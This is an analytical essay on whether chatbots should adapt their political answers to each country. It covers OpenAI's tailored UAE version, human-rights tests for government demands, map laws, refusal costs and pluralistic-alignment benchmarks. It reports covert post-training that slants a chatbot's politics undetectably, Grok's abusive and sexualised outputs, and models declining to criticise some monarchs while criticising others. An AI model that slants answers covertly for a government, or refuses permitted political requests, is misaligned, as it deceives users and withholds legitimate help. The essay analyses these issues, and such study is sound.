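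OpenAI adapts an existing model through post-training, because training a new one for each country would cost too much. The company can teach the model a dialect by making small adjustments that draw on examples already in the training data. The same method can change the chatbot's politics, and an outsider could not easily detect the change.

One anonymous person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE, the customer, hoped the chatbot would "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI may not have agreed to this.

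In consumer ChatGPT, such a line would break OpenAI's promise about the substance and balance of facts unless Emirati law required it, and OpenAI would then have to label what it had added. That promise is optional in a version for officials, so a diplomat who asked for a briefing on the war in Yemen could receive the monarchy's account without being told, and OpenAI would not have broken its promise.

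A chatbot that follows government policy is defensible as a drafting tool for ministries. Ministries everywhere expect their staff to write in line with that policy, and a tool that does the same deceives few of its users. The defence fails if the government puts the same chatbot into a public service or a classroom, where people expect information. OpenAI's ban on large-scale manipulation might then apply, but its policy does not define how much slant counts as manipulation.

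Refusing would also be costly for OpenAI. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Albergotti reported that chief executive Sam Altman was seeking another $50 billion, with Abu Dhabi as a possible source. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the UAE is also to host a one-gigawatt computing cluster.

The partnership has since grown, but most of the work made public is administrative. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports four agreements signed on 2 November. In one pilot, already running for food imports, OpenAI's models help officials check applications against Abu Dhabi's rules. Each assessment can be traced to a particular rule, and officials make the final decision. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, says the aim is to cut processing times from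 days to minutes. Neither OpenAI nor G42 appears to have announced the release of the tailored ChatGPT.

Another of the November agreements could matter more for what people read. Over five years, OpenAI and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will work together to bring OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE. If the schools receive versions that an organisation runs, the promises about balance and notices will be optional for them too. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* reports that OpenAI can now run its models for business and education customers on machines inside the country. This keeps their data there but does not in itself affect the answers.

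### The Estonian pilot

OpenAI has adapted a version of ChatGPT to Estonia's curriculum and teaching methods and is testing it with students. The version is part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for educational institutions, and has no reported political restrictions. A student who asks for help with an essay could get an explanation in Estonian that matches the lesson. Only about a million people speak the language, so a global company might otherwise give it little attention.

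But even a curriculum contains political judgements. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, while Russia's government maintains that Estonia joined lawfully. The historical evidence supports the Estonian account, so a chatbot can follow the curriculum on this point without distorting anything. OpenAI would face a conflict if a curriculum departed from the evidence. Estonian students have no stronger formal protection from a political line than users in the UAE, because ChatGPT Edu is also a product for organisations. They are protected mostly because their government has not asked for one.

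### When a company does not adapt

Turkey took the best-known action against a chatbot's political answers. In July 2025 Grok, which replies publicly to users on the social network X, produced vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered the offending content blocked, about 50 posts according to press reports. Insulting the president is punishable by up to four years in prison in Turkey.

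The Turkish case is weaker evidence for localisation than it first appears. xAI had just instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, and in the same week the chatbot praised Hitler in English. xAI removed posts and withdrew the instruction. Grok's behaviour therefore violated the standards of many countries, and a better global version would have avoided most of the trouble in Turkey. The court could also block Grok's replies individually because they were public. For private conversations, a state has to either press the company to change the chatbot or block the whole service.

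Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised pictures of real women and children without their consent. X responded partly by adapting Grok to local laws, preventing it from creating images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. Both countries restored access within weeks, after the company promised safeguards.

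These blocks show that governments will cut off a chatbot and that a company can adapt quickly. But people in many countries condemn sexual images made without consent, so the episode is weak evidence of how a government would react to a political answer it disliked. Italy's action in 2023 concerned privacy. Outside China, the claim that a chatbot company must adapt its political answers or lose the market rests more on the history of search engines and social networks than on that of chatbots.

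### Whose values count as local

Critics object that "local values" often means the government's values. OpenAI describes OpenAI for Countries as "rooted in democratic values", and its first partner was the UAE. Computer Weekly reported that shortly before the partnership, the American organisation Freedom House had ranked the UAE among the worst countries in the world for political rights and civil liberties. The country's residents, most of whom are foreign nationals, did not elect the monarchy. A chatbot that followed the monarchy's views would not necessarily reflect those of residents.

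Supporters reply that the alternative is also undemocratic. People in Abu Dhabi did not elect OpenAI, and a company that rejects a government's account of local values has to substitute its own. Some governments are at least accountable to their citizens, and all of them make laws that companies must obey to operate in their countries. In an authoritarian state, the need to obey the law is a practical reason to comply, but it is not evidence that the restrictions express what the public wants.

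Companies can separate the public's preferences from the government's by letting people choose between a local and a global chatbot. Users who want a local dialect, a more formal tone or examples from their own curriculum will choose a version that offers them, even if the global one remains available. A political restriction that works only when nobody can opt out probably serves someone other than the user. OpenAI plans to keep the global ChatGPT available in the UAE, which would give some users this choice. Their choices would not show whether they want limits set by law, because those apply to both versions. Civil servants and pupils also have no choice if their institution has picked the chatbot.

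### National models as an alternative

A country could instead sponsor its own model. Amrani (2026), commenting on Semafor's report about the UAE version, asks why the UAE does not rely on the models it has developed locally, "even if they are not as advanced". The country has several, including Falcon, from a state research institute, and Jais, an Arabic and English model that a G42 company helped build. Officials presumably want the best system available. Albergotti's account suggests the same, since the UAE has spent years on its own models and still turned to OpenAI.

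National models have advantages for small languages. Their sponsors can collect local texts that a global company would overlook and can keep the system running if a foreign supplier withdraws. Singapore funds SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Swiss public institutions have built Apertus and published its training data and methods along with its weights, so outsiders can check what went into it far more closely than they can with an adapted ChatGPT.

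Owning a model does not settle the dispute over its values, however. A government that pays for a model may find it easier to impose a political line on its own researchers than on a foreign company with a reputation to protect abroad. Some national models are also built on foreign ones. K2 Think, a reasoning model from Abu Dhabi, is based on Alibaba's Qwen, as is one version of SEA-LION. Teams that build on Qwen save most of the cost of training, but they have to test for any restrictions in its weights.

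## The view that one human-rights standard should apply everywhere

Under the first two views, outlawing a statement is usually enough to keep it out of a chatbot's answers. Even OpenAI, which promises to give everyone the same facts, makes exceptions where the law requires them. People who favour a single human-rights standard want companies to judge such laws by the same test in every country before deciding whether to comply.

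### Article 19 and its three-part test

The test comes from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. The article protects the right to hold opinions without exception. It also protects the freedom to look for, receive and pass on information and ideas on any subject, including across borders, but lets states restrict this freedom under certain conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a protest is looking for information, and someone who asks it for a flyer is preparing to pass information on.

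A committee of independent experts monitors the treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains the conditions that a restriction must meet:

- Legality: the law must be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it must not give officials unlimited discretion. Religious or customary law is not enough.
- Legitimate aim: the restriction must protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. No other aim counts, and a restriction that protects morals must not rest on a single tradition.
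- Necessity and proportionality: the restriction must work, must be the least intrusive measure that would, and must be proportionate to the interest at stake.

The government must prove that a restriction meets all three conditions. To prove necessity, it must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". The committee does not give governments a "margin of appreciation", or some leeway to judge their own needs, although the European Court of Human Rights, which applies a separate treaty, allows one.

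### A law against insulting a king

Thailand joined the covenant in 1996, so the test fairly applies to its lèse-majesté law. The law punishes anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, the queen, the heir or the regent.

A court could decide either way on legality. The law is public, but the word "insults" is vague, so someone designing a flyer cannot easily tell whether a joke about the king's spending would be a crime.

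Thailand's law on offences against the monarchy probably has a legitimate aim. A king has a reputation to protect, as other people do, and the country's criminal code treats these offences as a matter of national security.

Thailand's law against insulting the king fails the test of necessity. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that even heads of state are "legitimately subject to criticism and political opposition", and that insulting a public figure does not alone justify a penalty. The committee also objects to heavier penalties based only on who the target is, but Thailand allows up to fifteen years in prison for insulting the king and at most two for ordinary defamation. A civil lawsuit would protect the king's reputation while restricting speech less, and the committee considers prison inappropriate for any defamation. Only the law's ban on threats might meet the test, because a threat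 can put a person in danger.

A company that applied this test would have no human-rights reason to refuse a flyer criticising the Thai king. However, the committee only "expresses concern" about lèse-majesté laws, while the Oversight Board describes laws that penalise criticism of authority as incompatible with the covenant. The Board's conclusion follows from the test, but a government could point out that the committee did not condemn every such law.

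### A law against inciting violence

A law that makes it a crime to urge others to commit violence that is likely to follow soon meets the condition of legality, because speakers can tell from its wording what to avoid. A ban on "extremism" might not meet that condition, so the committee wants governments to define such terms clearly, along with offences such as "glorifying" terrorism.

The law aims to protect other people's lives and public order, and both aims are legitimate. It also meets the necessity condition. If a speaker tells an armed crowd to burn down a migrants' hostel, the threat is direct and immediate, and a milder measure would probably come too late.

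A government can still misuse a good law. The committee requires courts and officials to apply it proportionately, and prosecuting a historian for explaining why rebels took up arms would be disproportionate. A chatbot company has to make the same distinction. Its chatbot should refuse to write the speech to the crowd but answer the question about the rebels.

Article 20 of the covenant requires states to prohibit "propaganda for war" and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. IRIS, a European media-law newsletter, notes that these bans must also meet the conditions in Article 19.

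Only some of China's content bans could pass the same test. Those on terrorism and ethnic hatred have legitimate aims, and could pass if officials defined the terms narrowly. Protecting the nation's image, however, is not a permitted aim. The UN Human Rights Committee also rules out penalising media or websites solely for criticising the government or its political system. A company could therefore accept some of China's bans on human-rights grounds, but not those that most distinguish China's rules from other countries' rules.

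### When national law and human rights conflict

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights whether or not the local government does. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles in 2011, although the United Nations acknowledges that they are not legally binding in themselves.

Under Principle 23, companies should obey the law wherever they operate and look for ways to honour human rights when the law conflicts with them. The official commentary, reproduced in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*, recognises that a company may be unable to do so fully. It asks companies in that position to respect rights "to the greatest extent possible in the circumstances" and to be able to show what they did, but it does not tell them to break the law.

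A company can interpret a law narrowly, as BIICL, a London institute for international law, recommends. It can also ask its own government for help. Norway encourages companies to contact its embassies or foreign ministry if a host country makes a demand, such as a request to keep information secret, that conflicts with international guidelines. Few governments offer such advice. An archived review by Global NAPs found no reference to Principle 23 in the business and human rights plans of 17 of the 19 countries it listed.

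The United Nations also expects companies to pay attention to what their customers do. If a company causes or contributes to a violation, it should stop. If the company is linked to the violation only through a customer's conduct, it should use whatever influence it has over the customer and try to gain more. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that leaving might do.

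This is stricter than OpenAI's localisation policy, which makes the promises about balance and notices optional for versions that organisations run. If a government asked OpenAI to train a school chatbot to leave out criticism of its rulers, and OpenAI agreed, the company would arguably be contributing to a human-rights violation, because its own staff would have trained the model to leave the criticism out. Under the Guiding Principles, the government's request would not excuse that.

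### What social networks learned

Internet companies began to turn these ideas into procedures after a series of scandals. In one, Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information that helped them imprison the journalist Shi Tao. According to FindLaw, the companies could either stay out of countries that censor or enter and find themselves complying with censors' requests. In 2008 Yahoo, Microsoft and Google joined investors, academics and human-rights groups to launch the Global Network Initiative and *The GNI Principles*, a set of commitments on free expression and privacy.

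The Global Network Initiative's *Implementation Guidelines* describe how a member company should handle a government's demand to restrict content. The company asks the government to follow its own legal procedures and to put the demand in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the responsible official. It interprets both the demand and the government's jurisdiction narrowly. If the demand still looks too broad or unlawful, the company can ask officials to change it or, in selected cases, challenge it in court. When the company blocks content, it tells users why and on whose authority. Independent assessors review each member every two years.

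Members also promise not to enter voluntary agreements that limit users' expression in ways that conflict with the principles. This matters for chatbots because a government may be a company's customer as well as its regulator. A member would probably break this promise if it signed a contract to train a public chatbot to follow a ruling family's political line.

The networks' best-known method is to block content only in the country concerned. In August 2020 the Thai government demanded that Facebook block Royalist Marketplace, a group in which more than a million members discussed the monarchy. Facebook hid the group from users in Thailand and told them that a Thai ministry had requested it. It also said that the demand violated international human-rights law and announced a legal challenge. The group stayed open to everyone else, so Thai law did not decide what people in other countries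 could read. But the block kept the group from Thais, who had the most reason to discuss their king. The group's founder opened a replacement, which attracted hundreds of thousands of members within days.

### The Oversight Board's recommendations to AI companies

The Oversight Board found in an experiment that models declined to criticise repressive governments more than twice as often as other governments, and it wants AI companies to adopt these practices now. It recommends that they publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights, and disclose the demands they receive and how they respond. This would cover demands about training, fine-tuning and pre-release review as well as those about a chatbot already in use. A company that followed the recommendation in China would have to disclose what officials asked it to change before registration.

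The Board also wants companies to tell users when a restriction has affected an answer, and to name the country and the rule. OpenAI promises to say when it omits content because of the law. The Board would require the same for omissions caused by company policies, formal government requests and informal pressure. It would also have companies warn the businesses and governments that build on their models, for example in the technical documents published with each model.

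The Board has some evidence that such notices are practical. It recommended that Meta tell users when a government request led to the removal of their posts. Meta did so in 2024 and published evidence that users had received the notices. CDT (2022), a digital-rights group in Washington, argues that notices give users a chance to challenge restrictions and show the public how governments obtain those restrictions.

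The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* similarly recommends that companies apply the three-part test to government demands concerning AI services and notify users case by case "where legally possible". That qualification leaves the same gap as OpenAI's policy, because a government can ban the notice.

A larger difficulty in applying these practices to chatbots is that a model may have learned from its training data to avoid criticising a king, without any official having asked for it. A social network, by contrast, knows when it has received a demand and which post it has hidden. Suzor accepts in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checks by companies could explain many of the Board's results better than deliberate censorship could. A list of government requests would miss such cases, so the Board also recommends that companies look for and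 correct restrictions their models have learned by accident, at every stage from the choice of training data to the finished product. Of the Board's proposals, this one has the least precedent in the work of social networks.

The networks' own record is also uneven. In 2020 Ranking Digital Rights' *F5a. Process for responding to government demands to restrict content or accounts* scored companies on how clearly they disclosed their procedures. Apple, Google and Twitter scored 100%, Facebook 46%, Alibaba and Baidu 7%, and Amazon and Tencent zero. The scores measure only openness, so a company could score 100% and still comply with every demand. Openness has not deterred governments either. Overbroad demands have grown since 2008, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Addressing New Trends in Platform Governance and Information Integrity in GNI Assessments*.

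### Whom the covenant binds

Some of the governments with the strictest limits have never ratified the covenant. China has only signed it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have done neither. Supporters reply that most countries have joined. By 2011 the covenant bound more than 165 countries, according to the Justice Initiative's *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011). They include Thailand, Cambodia and Turkey, so a company can cite Article 19 to those governments as a commitment they have already made.

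For countries that have not joined, supporters rely on the Guiding Principles. Their benchmark includes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and companies are expected to follow it everywhere. This gives a company a reason for its own policy but does not refute the Chinese government's complaint that foreigners are applying a standard it never accepted.

Governments that have joined the covenant may also interpret it differently. The committee's general comment is an authoritative interpretation, but it is not a treaty, and no world court enforces it. Thai courts still convict people of insulting the king. A company can explain why it thinks those convictions violate the covenant, but it cannot cite a ruling that obliges Thailand to agree.

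Another objection is that the covenant binds states, not companies. Supporters answer that a state's order to a chatbot company is still an act of the state. The UN Human Rights Committee applies Article 19 to restrictions on websites, search engines and other electronic systems for spreading information, a description broad enough to include chatbots. Governments that build their own models have the same duties. The Global Network Initiative recommends that governments apply the three-part test to any limits on information in their national AI projects.

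The answer is weaker when a company restricts its chatbot on its own initiative. The legality requirement, for instance, has no exact equivalent, because a company's policy is not a law. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should avoid harming people's rights. This fills part of the gap, but a company that ignores the principles breaks no treaty.

### Where democracies disagree

Democracies that have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still disagree about which statements to forbid. The United States ratified it in 1992 but rejected any duty under Article 20 that would restrict speech protected by the US Constitution. Many European countries punish incitement to hatred that would be legal in the United States.

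Even the committee has been inconsistent on Holocaust denial. In the general comment, it rejects laws that punish opinions about historical facts. But in 1996 it had accepted France's conviction of Robert Faurisson, who denied that the Nazis used gas chambers to murder Jews. It reasoned that his statements could strengthen antisemitism. Whether Germany's law meets the committee's standard may therefore depend on whether it treats denial in a given case as an opinion about the past or as an attack on Jews living today. The committee also rejects most blasphemy laws, which many governments defend.

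Supporters can reply that Article 19 limits the restrictions states may impose, and that states need not impose any beyond the bans in Article 20. If Germany's law is within those limits, a company can follow it in Germany and leave American users under American law. This reply is sound, but it means that chatbots would still differ between countries under a single standard. The standard would only reduce the number of local restrictions a company should accept.

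### The risk of losing access

A company that resists a government may lose access to the whole country, which is also an argument for localisation. China already keeps out most foreign AI models through what Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues call a de facto ban.

Supporters reply that the standard does not require companies to leave a country whenever they face an unjust law. The Global Network Initiative asks members to consider the effects on human rights before entering or leaving a market. A company might obey a narrow order, tell users about it and keep answering all other questions.

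Government pressure does not always lead to a ban. In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave users an answer stating that some experts had called the Indian prime minister's policies fascist. The government accused Google of breaking Indian internet rules and issued an advisory that required approval before AI launches, according to Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*. Officials dropped the approval requirement within weeks, after criticism from start-ups and investors, and Gemini stayed available. But Google did not openly defend the answer. It said that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics and that it was working to improve it, so the case does not show that a company can safely defy a government.

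This flexibility is dangerous because a company that need only respect rights as far as circumstances permit can comply with almost any demand and say it had no choice. The main safeguard is the company's duty to show its efforts, which works only if the company is allowed to disclose the demand. In China, a company could hardly offer a public chatbot that met the government's tests on political content and still claim to respect Article 19, so it would have to stay out or admit that it was falling short of the standard.

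### A right to ask and a duty to write

Even if everyone accepted the standard, it would not settle what a company should do when no government is involved. Article 19 protects a person who asks for a flyer criticising a president, but that does not mean every company must write it. A printer who turns away leaflets from all political parties does not violate their freedom of expression. The UN Human Rights Committee also recognises a freedom not to express an opinion. However, it was writing about people, and it would be more controversial for a company to claim that freedom for its chatbot.

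The human-rights standard gives a strong reason to object if a company will write protest flyers about the British king but not the Thai one for a user in Australia, because the company is in effect applying Thai law where Thailand has no authority. The reason to object is much weaker if the company declines to write protest flyers about any leader, since that is a choice about its product.

The weaker objection is more convincing if a few companies dominate the market, because people may have few alternatives when every leading chatbot refuses. The United Nations counts a company's omissions among the activities that can harm human rights. But someone who cannot get a flyer from a chatbot can still write one. How much a refusal harms that person depends on how much people come to rely on chatbots for political writing, which the covenant's drafters could not have considered.

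The standard also gives little guidance on how a chatbot should word an answer. It would stop a government from punishing a company because its chatbot called Taiwan a country, but it does not determine whether the chatbot should call Taiwan one.

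## The view that one careful answer can satisfy every country

Some people hope that a chatbot could word its answers to questions like Taiwan's status carefully enough for every country to accept them, so that companies would need no national versions. They imagine the chatbot either declining every question that offends some country or reporting what each side believes without endorsing any of it.

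### The case for declining

A company that declines sensitive questions everywhere does not need to know where its users live. This helps developers of open-weight models, who never see who runs them. The company also avoids judging which government is right, and it treats users in Bangkok and London the same way. Adapting replies to the user's location does not always prevent offence, because a reply that is harmless in London can reach Bangkok in a screenshot within minutes. A refusal also does the user little harm if a search engine can answer the same question.

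Google tried this with elections in 2024, when it restricted what Gemini would say about them in every country that held one. Gemini pointed users to Google's search engine instead.

OpenAI reasons similarly about its own highest rules. The Model Spec instructs its models to "default to inaction" if two of those rules conflict. Most of the rules are prohibitions, which a model rarely breaks by doing nothing.

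### The case for reporting each side

Suppose a user asks which country Kashmir belongs to. A balanced reply would explain that India and Pakistan both claim the whole region and each govern part of it, and that China governs another part. All of this is true whether the user is in Delhi, Islamabad or Beijing, and it tells the user far more than a refusal would.

A careful answer works because reporting a claim is different from making it. A chatbot that writes "Pakistan claims Kashmir" has not said that Kashmir belongs to Pakistan, so in principle an Indian official has nothing to deny. Encyclopedias and news agencies have long relied on this distinction.

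Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes this kind of answer as the company's aim for its chatbot. Claude should present several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus", prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and describe each side's views in terms that side would recognise. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate on any topic, so Claude does not have to treat a settled fact as one opinion among several.

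### When countries share an acceptable reply

A chatbot can satisfy every country with a single reply to a question only if there is at least one reply that all of them permit. A refusal counts as a reply, so it too works everywhere only if every country permits it.

Banning a statement doesn't ban refusing to discuss the subject, so a chatbot that refuses can comply with any number of bans, even contradictory ones. For example, a chatbot that declined to discuss the Ottoman Empire's killing of Armenians would have broken neither Turkish nor Swiss law. Turkish prosecutors have charged writers who called the killing a genocide, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted a Turkish politician for denying that it was one. The European Court of Human Rights later found that the Swiss conviction violated his freedom of expression.

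If a government requires a chatbot to state an official position, the chatbot cannot comply by refusing to answer. When two governments each require it to say that the same island is theirs, no coherent answer can satisfy both. The chatbot could assert both claims, but it would contradict itself, and each government would object to the other's claim.

No answer can satisfy every country if even one requires a chatbot to state a position that another forbids. China claims Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India governs. If China required a chatbot to say that the state is Chinese and India forbade it, no reply would satisfy both, even though India would have accepted silence.

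Checking countries two at a time can also miss a conflict. For example, country A might accept a reply that states its own claim or one that reports both sides' claims. Its ally, B, might accept a reply that states A's claim or a refusal to answer. A third country, C, might accept a refusal or a report of both sides' claims. Any two of these countries can agree on a reply, but no reply is acceptable to all three.

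In practice, governments mostly ban chatbots from saying certain things. The clearest exception is China, which requires chatbots to answer certain questions, but companies write those questions themselves and could probably leave out any about the Indian border. So far, no two governments appear to have required the same chatbot to give contradictory official positions.

### Disputed borders and map laws

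India and Pakistan each want maps to show Kashmir as theirs, which looks like an existing case of such a contradiction, but their laws require less than that.

India's *Criminal Law Amendment Act, 1961* makes it a crime to publish a map of India that differs from those of the Survey of India, the national mapping agency. Parliament added this clause in 1990. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, and a court can act only if the government complains.

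Pakistan's law is harsher and explicitly covers digital maps. The *Surveying and Mapping (Amendment) Act, 2020* bars anyone from printing, displaying or circulating an "incorrect and unofficial" map of Pakistan or any part of it. Offenders face up to five years in prison, a fine of five million rupees, or both. The official map, which the prime minister unveiled in August 2020, includes the part of Kashmir that India governs, according to Business Recorder's *Person could face hefty fine, five years in jail*.

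No map of all of Kashmir can comply with both laws. But a chatbot can obey both by declining to draw one, because each law only bans maps other than the official one and doesn't require anyone to publish a map.

A chatbot can avoid showing a map of a disputed border, but a navigation app or an atlas cannot. China's 2017 *Surveying and Mapping Law* requires internet map services to use officially approved maps, according to China Justice Observer (2017). Online map companies often handle disputed borders by showing different lines to users in different countries instead of giving everyone the same answer. Chatbots are likely to face the same problem when businesses build them into products that need maps. *MIB cautions TV channels on AI use* (Sultan, 2026) reports that India's broadcasting ministry advised private television channels in October to be careful with AI and to use authentic maps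 of India.

Leaving out only the disputed detail may not avoid the dispute. Chinese customs officers seized 60,000 maps meant for export, according to the BBC's *China seizes 60,000 maps over 'mislabelled' Taiwan*. The officers objected to the label on Taiwan and to omissions including some islands and the nine-dash line, which marks Beijing's claim to nearly all of the South China Sea.

### The cost of declining

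Even if every country accepts a refusal, a chatbot that obeys all of them may have to decline most questions. Suppose 50 countries each independently put 2% of questions off limits. The chance that all 50 accept a given question is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 0.36. The chatbot would therefore decline about 64% of questions, although no country asked it to decline more than 2%.

The result depends heavily on how far the countries' objections overlap.

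| Overlap among 50 countries that each object to 2% of questions | Share of questions declined |
|---|---|
| All 50 object to the same questions | 2% |
| Five independent blocs of ten, with identical objections within each bloc | About 10% |
| All 50 object independently | About 64% |
| No two countries object to the same question | 100% |

No one knows what share of questions each country objects to, or how much those objections overlap. Some restrictions do overlap, since nearly every state forbids incitement to terrorism and neighbouring countries often share taboos. Others can hardly overlap, such as the laws that protect Thailand's royal family and Cambodia's king. Each additional monarchy with such a law adds new forbidden questions.

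The loss would mostly affect the small share of conversations about politics, history and religion, as with wrong refusals under China's standard. It would also affect people whose own countries permit the answer. For example, a British student could not get help with an essay on the Thai monarchy because of a Thai law.

The policy would also reward governments for objecting. If one country's complaint removes an answer worldwide, a government can keep criticism out of the chatbot's answers abroad by objecting to more of them. Refusing to answer is also not neutral between the parties to a dispute. A chatbot that will not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square gives the Chinese government most of what it wants without giving the victims' families anything.

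### When the balanced answer is the offence

A balanced reply avoids these problems, but some governments object to the balance itself. In May 2011, Indian customs officers ordered stickers placed over a diagram in 28,000 copies of *The Economist*, as Dawn (2011) reported. The diagram showed how India, Pakistan and China divide control of Kashmir, the same information a careful chatbot would give.

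The practice lasted for years. Max Rodenbeck, The Economist's South Asia bureau chief, told the Indian news site Newslaundry that India could confiscate or ban an issue if any map in it did not show the borders India claims (*How the Indian government plays stamps and stickers with The Economist*, 2019). Newslaundry said it could not show its readers the magazine's latest response because it might be penalised too.

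When India's home minister presented the map clause to the upper house of parliament, he justified it by saying that showing incorrect boundaries "amounts to indirectly questioning the frontiers" of the country, according to the Rajya Sabha record, *Criminal Law Amendment (Amending) Bill, 1989* (1989). If a government officially holds that a border is settled, even a neutral report of a dispute contradicts it. Japan's government likewise maintains that there is no territorial dispute to resolve over the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims, though it does not punish people who say there is one.

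In India, a chatbot can probably give a balanced account of the Kashmir dispute more safely in words than on a map. The 1961 law punishes words that question the country's frontiers with up to three years in prison, but only if they are likely to harm its safety or security. Indian newspapers routinely report that Pakistan claims Kashmir. The law's clause on maps has no such condition, so even a balanced map may be illegal.

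Governments still press their territorial claims, even when a map is changed for unrelated reasons. According to Hindustan Times' *UN-backed world map must depict J&K, Ladakh accurately* (2026), India asked that a new world map backed by the United Nations depict Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh as Indian territory, though the change was meant to show the true sizes of countries, particularly in Africa.

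### Deciding which sides count

Even where governments tolerate a balanced reply, someone has to decide which positions to include. A reply about Kashmir that gives only India's and Pakistan's positions leaves out the Kashmiris who want independence from both.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that a balanced reply should include every reasonable answer. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They call this range of answers the Overton window, after the political science term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.

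Like OpenAI's rule on balance, this rule leaves open whose acceptance counts. A government that controls the news can also build support for its own position until that position qualifies as reasonable. A worldwide survey would not remove this influence, because many of the respondents would come from large countries.

Choosing answers by popularity can also let in falsehoods. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen range of acceptable answers leads to false balance, in which a weak claim is presented as equal to a strong one. They suggest that a chatbot could state how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that language models are poor at this. Such statements would help with questions of evidence, such as whether a massacre took place, but much less with disputes over sovereignty or religious doctrine, where the parties disagree on what counts as evidence.

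### What even-handedness tests measure

Anthropic tests Claude's political balance with pairs of requests on the same subject from opposing points of view. A tester might ask for an essay supporting the Democrats' healthcare policy, then for one supporting the Republicans'. A model loses marks if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. The November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies.

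Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. These models are now more than a year old, but their scores suggest that companies can make a chatbot treat the two main American parties similarly.

A model can get full marks by writing two equally one-sided essays, even though most users will see only one of them. Anthropic separately measured how often replies acknowledged opposing views, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%.

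The grading is also open to doubt, though Anthropic checked it. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's even-handedness grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A test graded this way would count some deflections as even-handed.

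A larger gap is that Anthropic focused on American politics and, as it acknowledges, did not assess international contexts. A test across countries would have to pair, for example, a flyer against the British king with one against the Thai king. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, compares Claude's 94% with the Oversight Board's finding that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against King Charles and refused all five against Thailand's king. The 94% belongs to a later model, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show how a chatbot could be fair to both American parties and still apply different rules to different countries.

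A chatbot with a perfect international score for even-handedness would still not satisfy every government. One that argued India's and Pakistan's claims to Kashmir equally well would get full marks but could offend both governments.

### Covering views, adapting to a group and matching a population

Researchers who work on *pluralistic alignment* try to build models that reflect disagreement among people instead of averaging it away. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, which lead to quite different chatbots. Consider the question of whether the law should allow euthanasia:

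- An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable views in its reply.
- A steerable model answers from whichever perspective someone specifies, such as that of a Catholic or a Dutch voter.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 70% of the population favours legal euthanasia, the model supports it in about 70% of conversations.

Only Overton pluralism offers a single answer for everyone. Steerability instead lets a company adapt one model to many countries. Matching a population is useful for simulating a survey but would be odd in a chatbot, because each user would receive one opinion, and some would receive a rare one with no sign that most people reject it. Sorensen and colleagues also ask whose opinions a general product such as ChatGPT should match. They found signs that ordinary post-training makes a model's answers less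 representative of the spread of human opinion, which suggests that companies would have to pursue representativeness deliberately.

A model can match the opinions of a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, one 80% in favour of a proposal and the other 20% in favour. A model that swapped the groups' opinions would be wrong about both groups but would still match the overall support of 50%.

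### How well models cover the range of views

The best evidence on coverage comes from the United States. For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans, who wrote down their views on issues such as gun control and voted on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. Participants also rated how well replies from eight models represented their views, and a reply counted as covering a group if the group's average rating was at least four out of five.

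The models covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints on average. Combining all eight would have raised coverage to only 69%. The test is demanding, since mentioning an opinion may not satisfy the people who hold it. But an answer meant to be acceptable to everyone has to pass such a test, and these replies did not, even within one country.

Coverage and neutrality may even conflict. On the 15 questions that also appeared in an earlier study of political slant, models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem less neutral, with a correlation of −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves out minority views. The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

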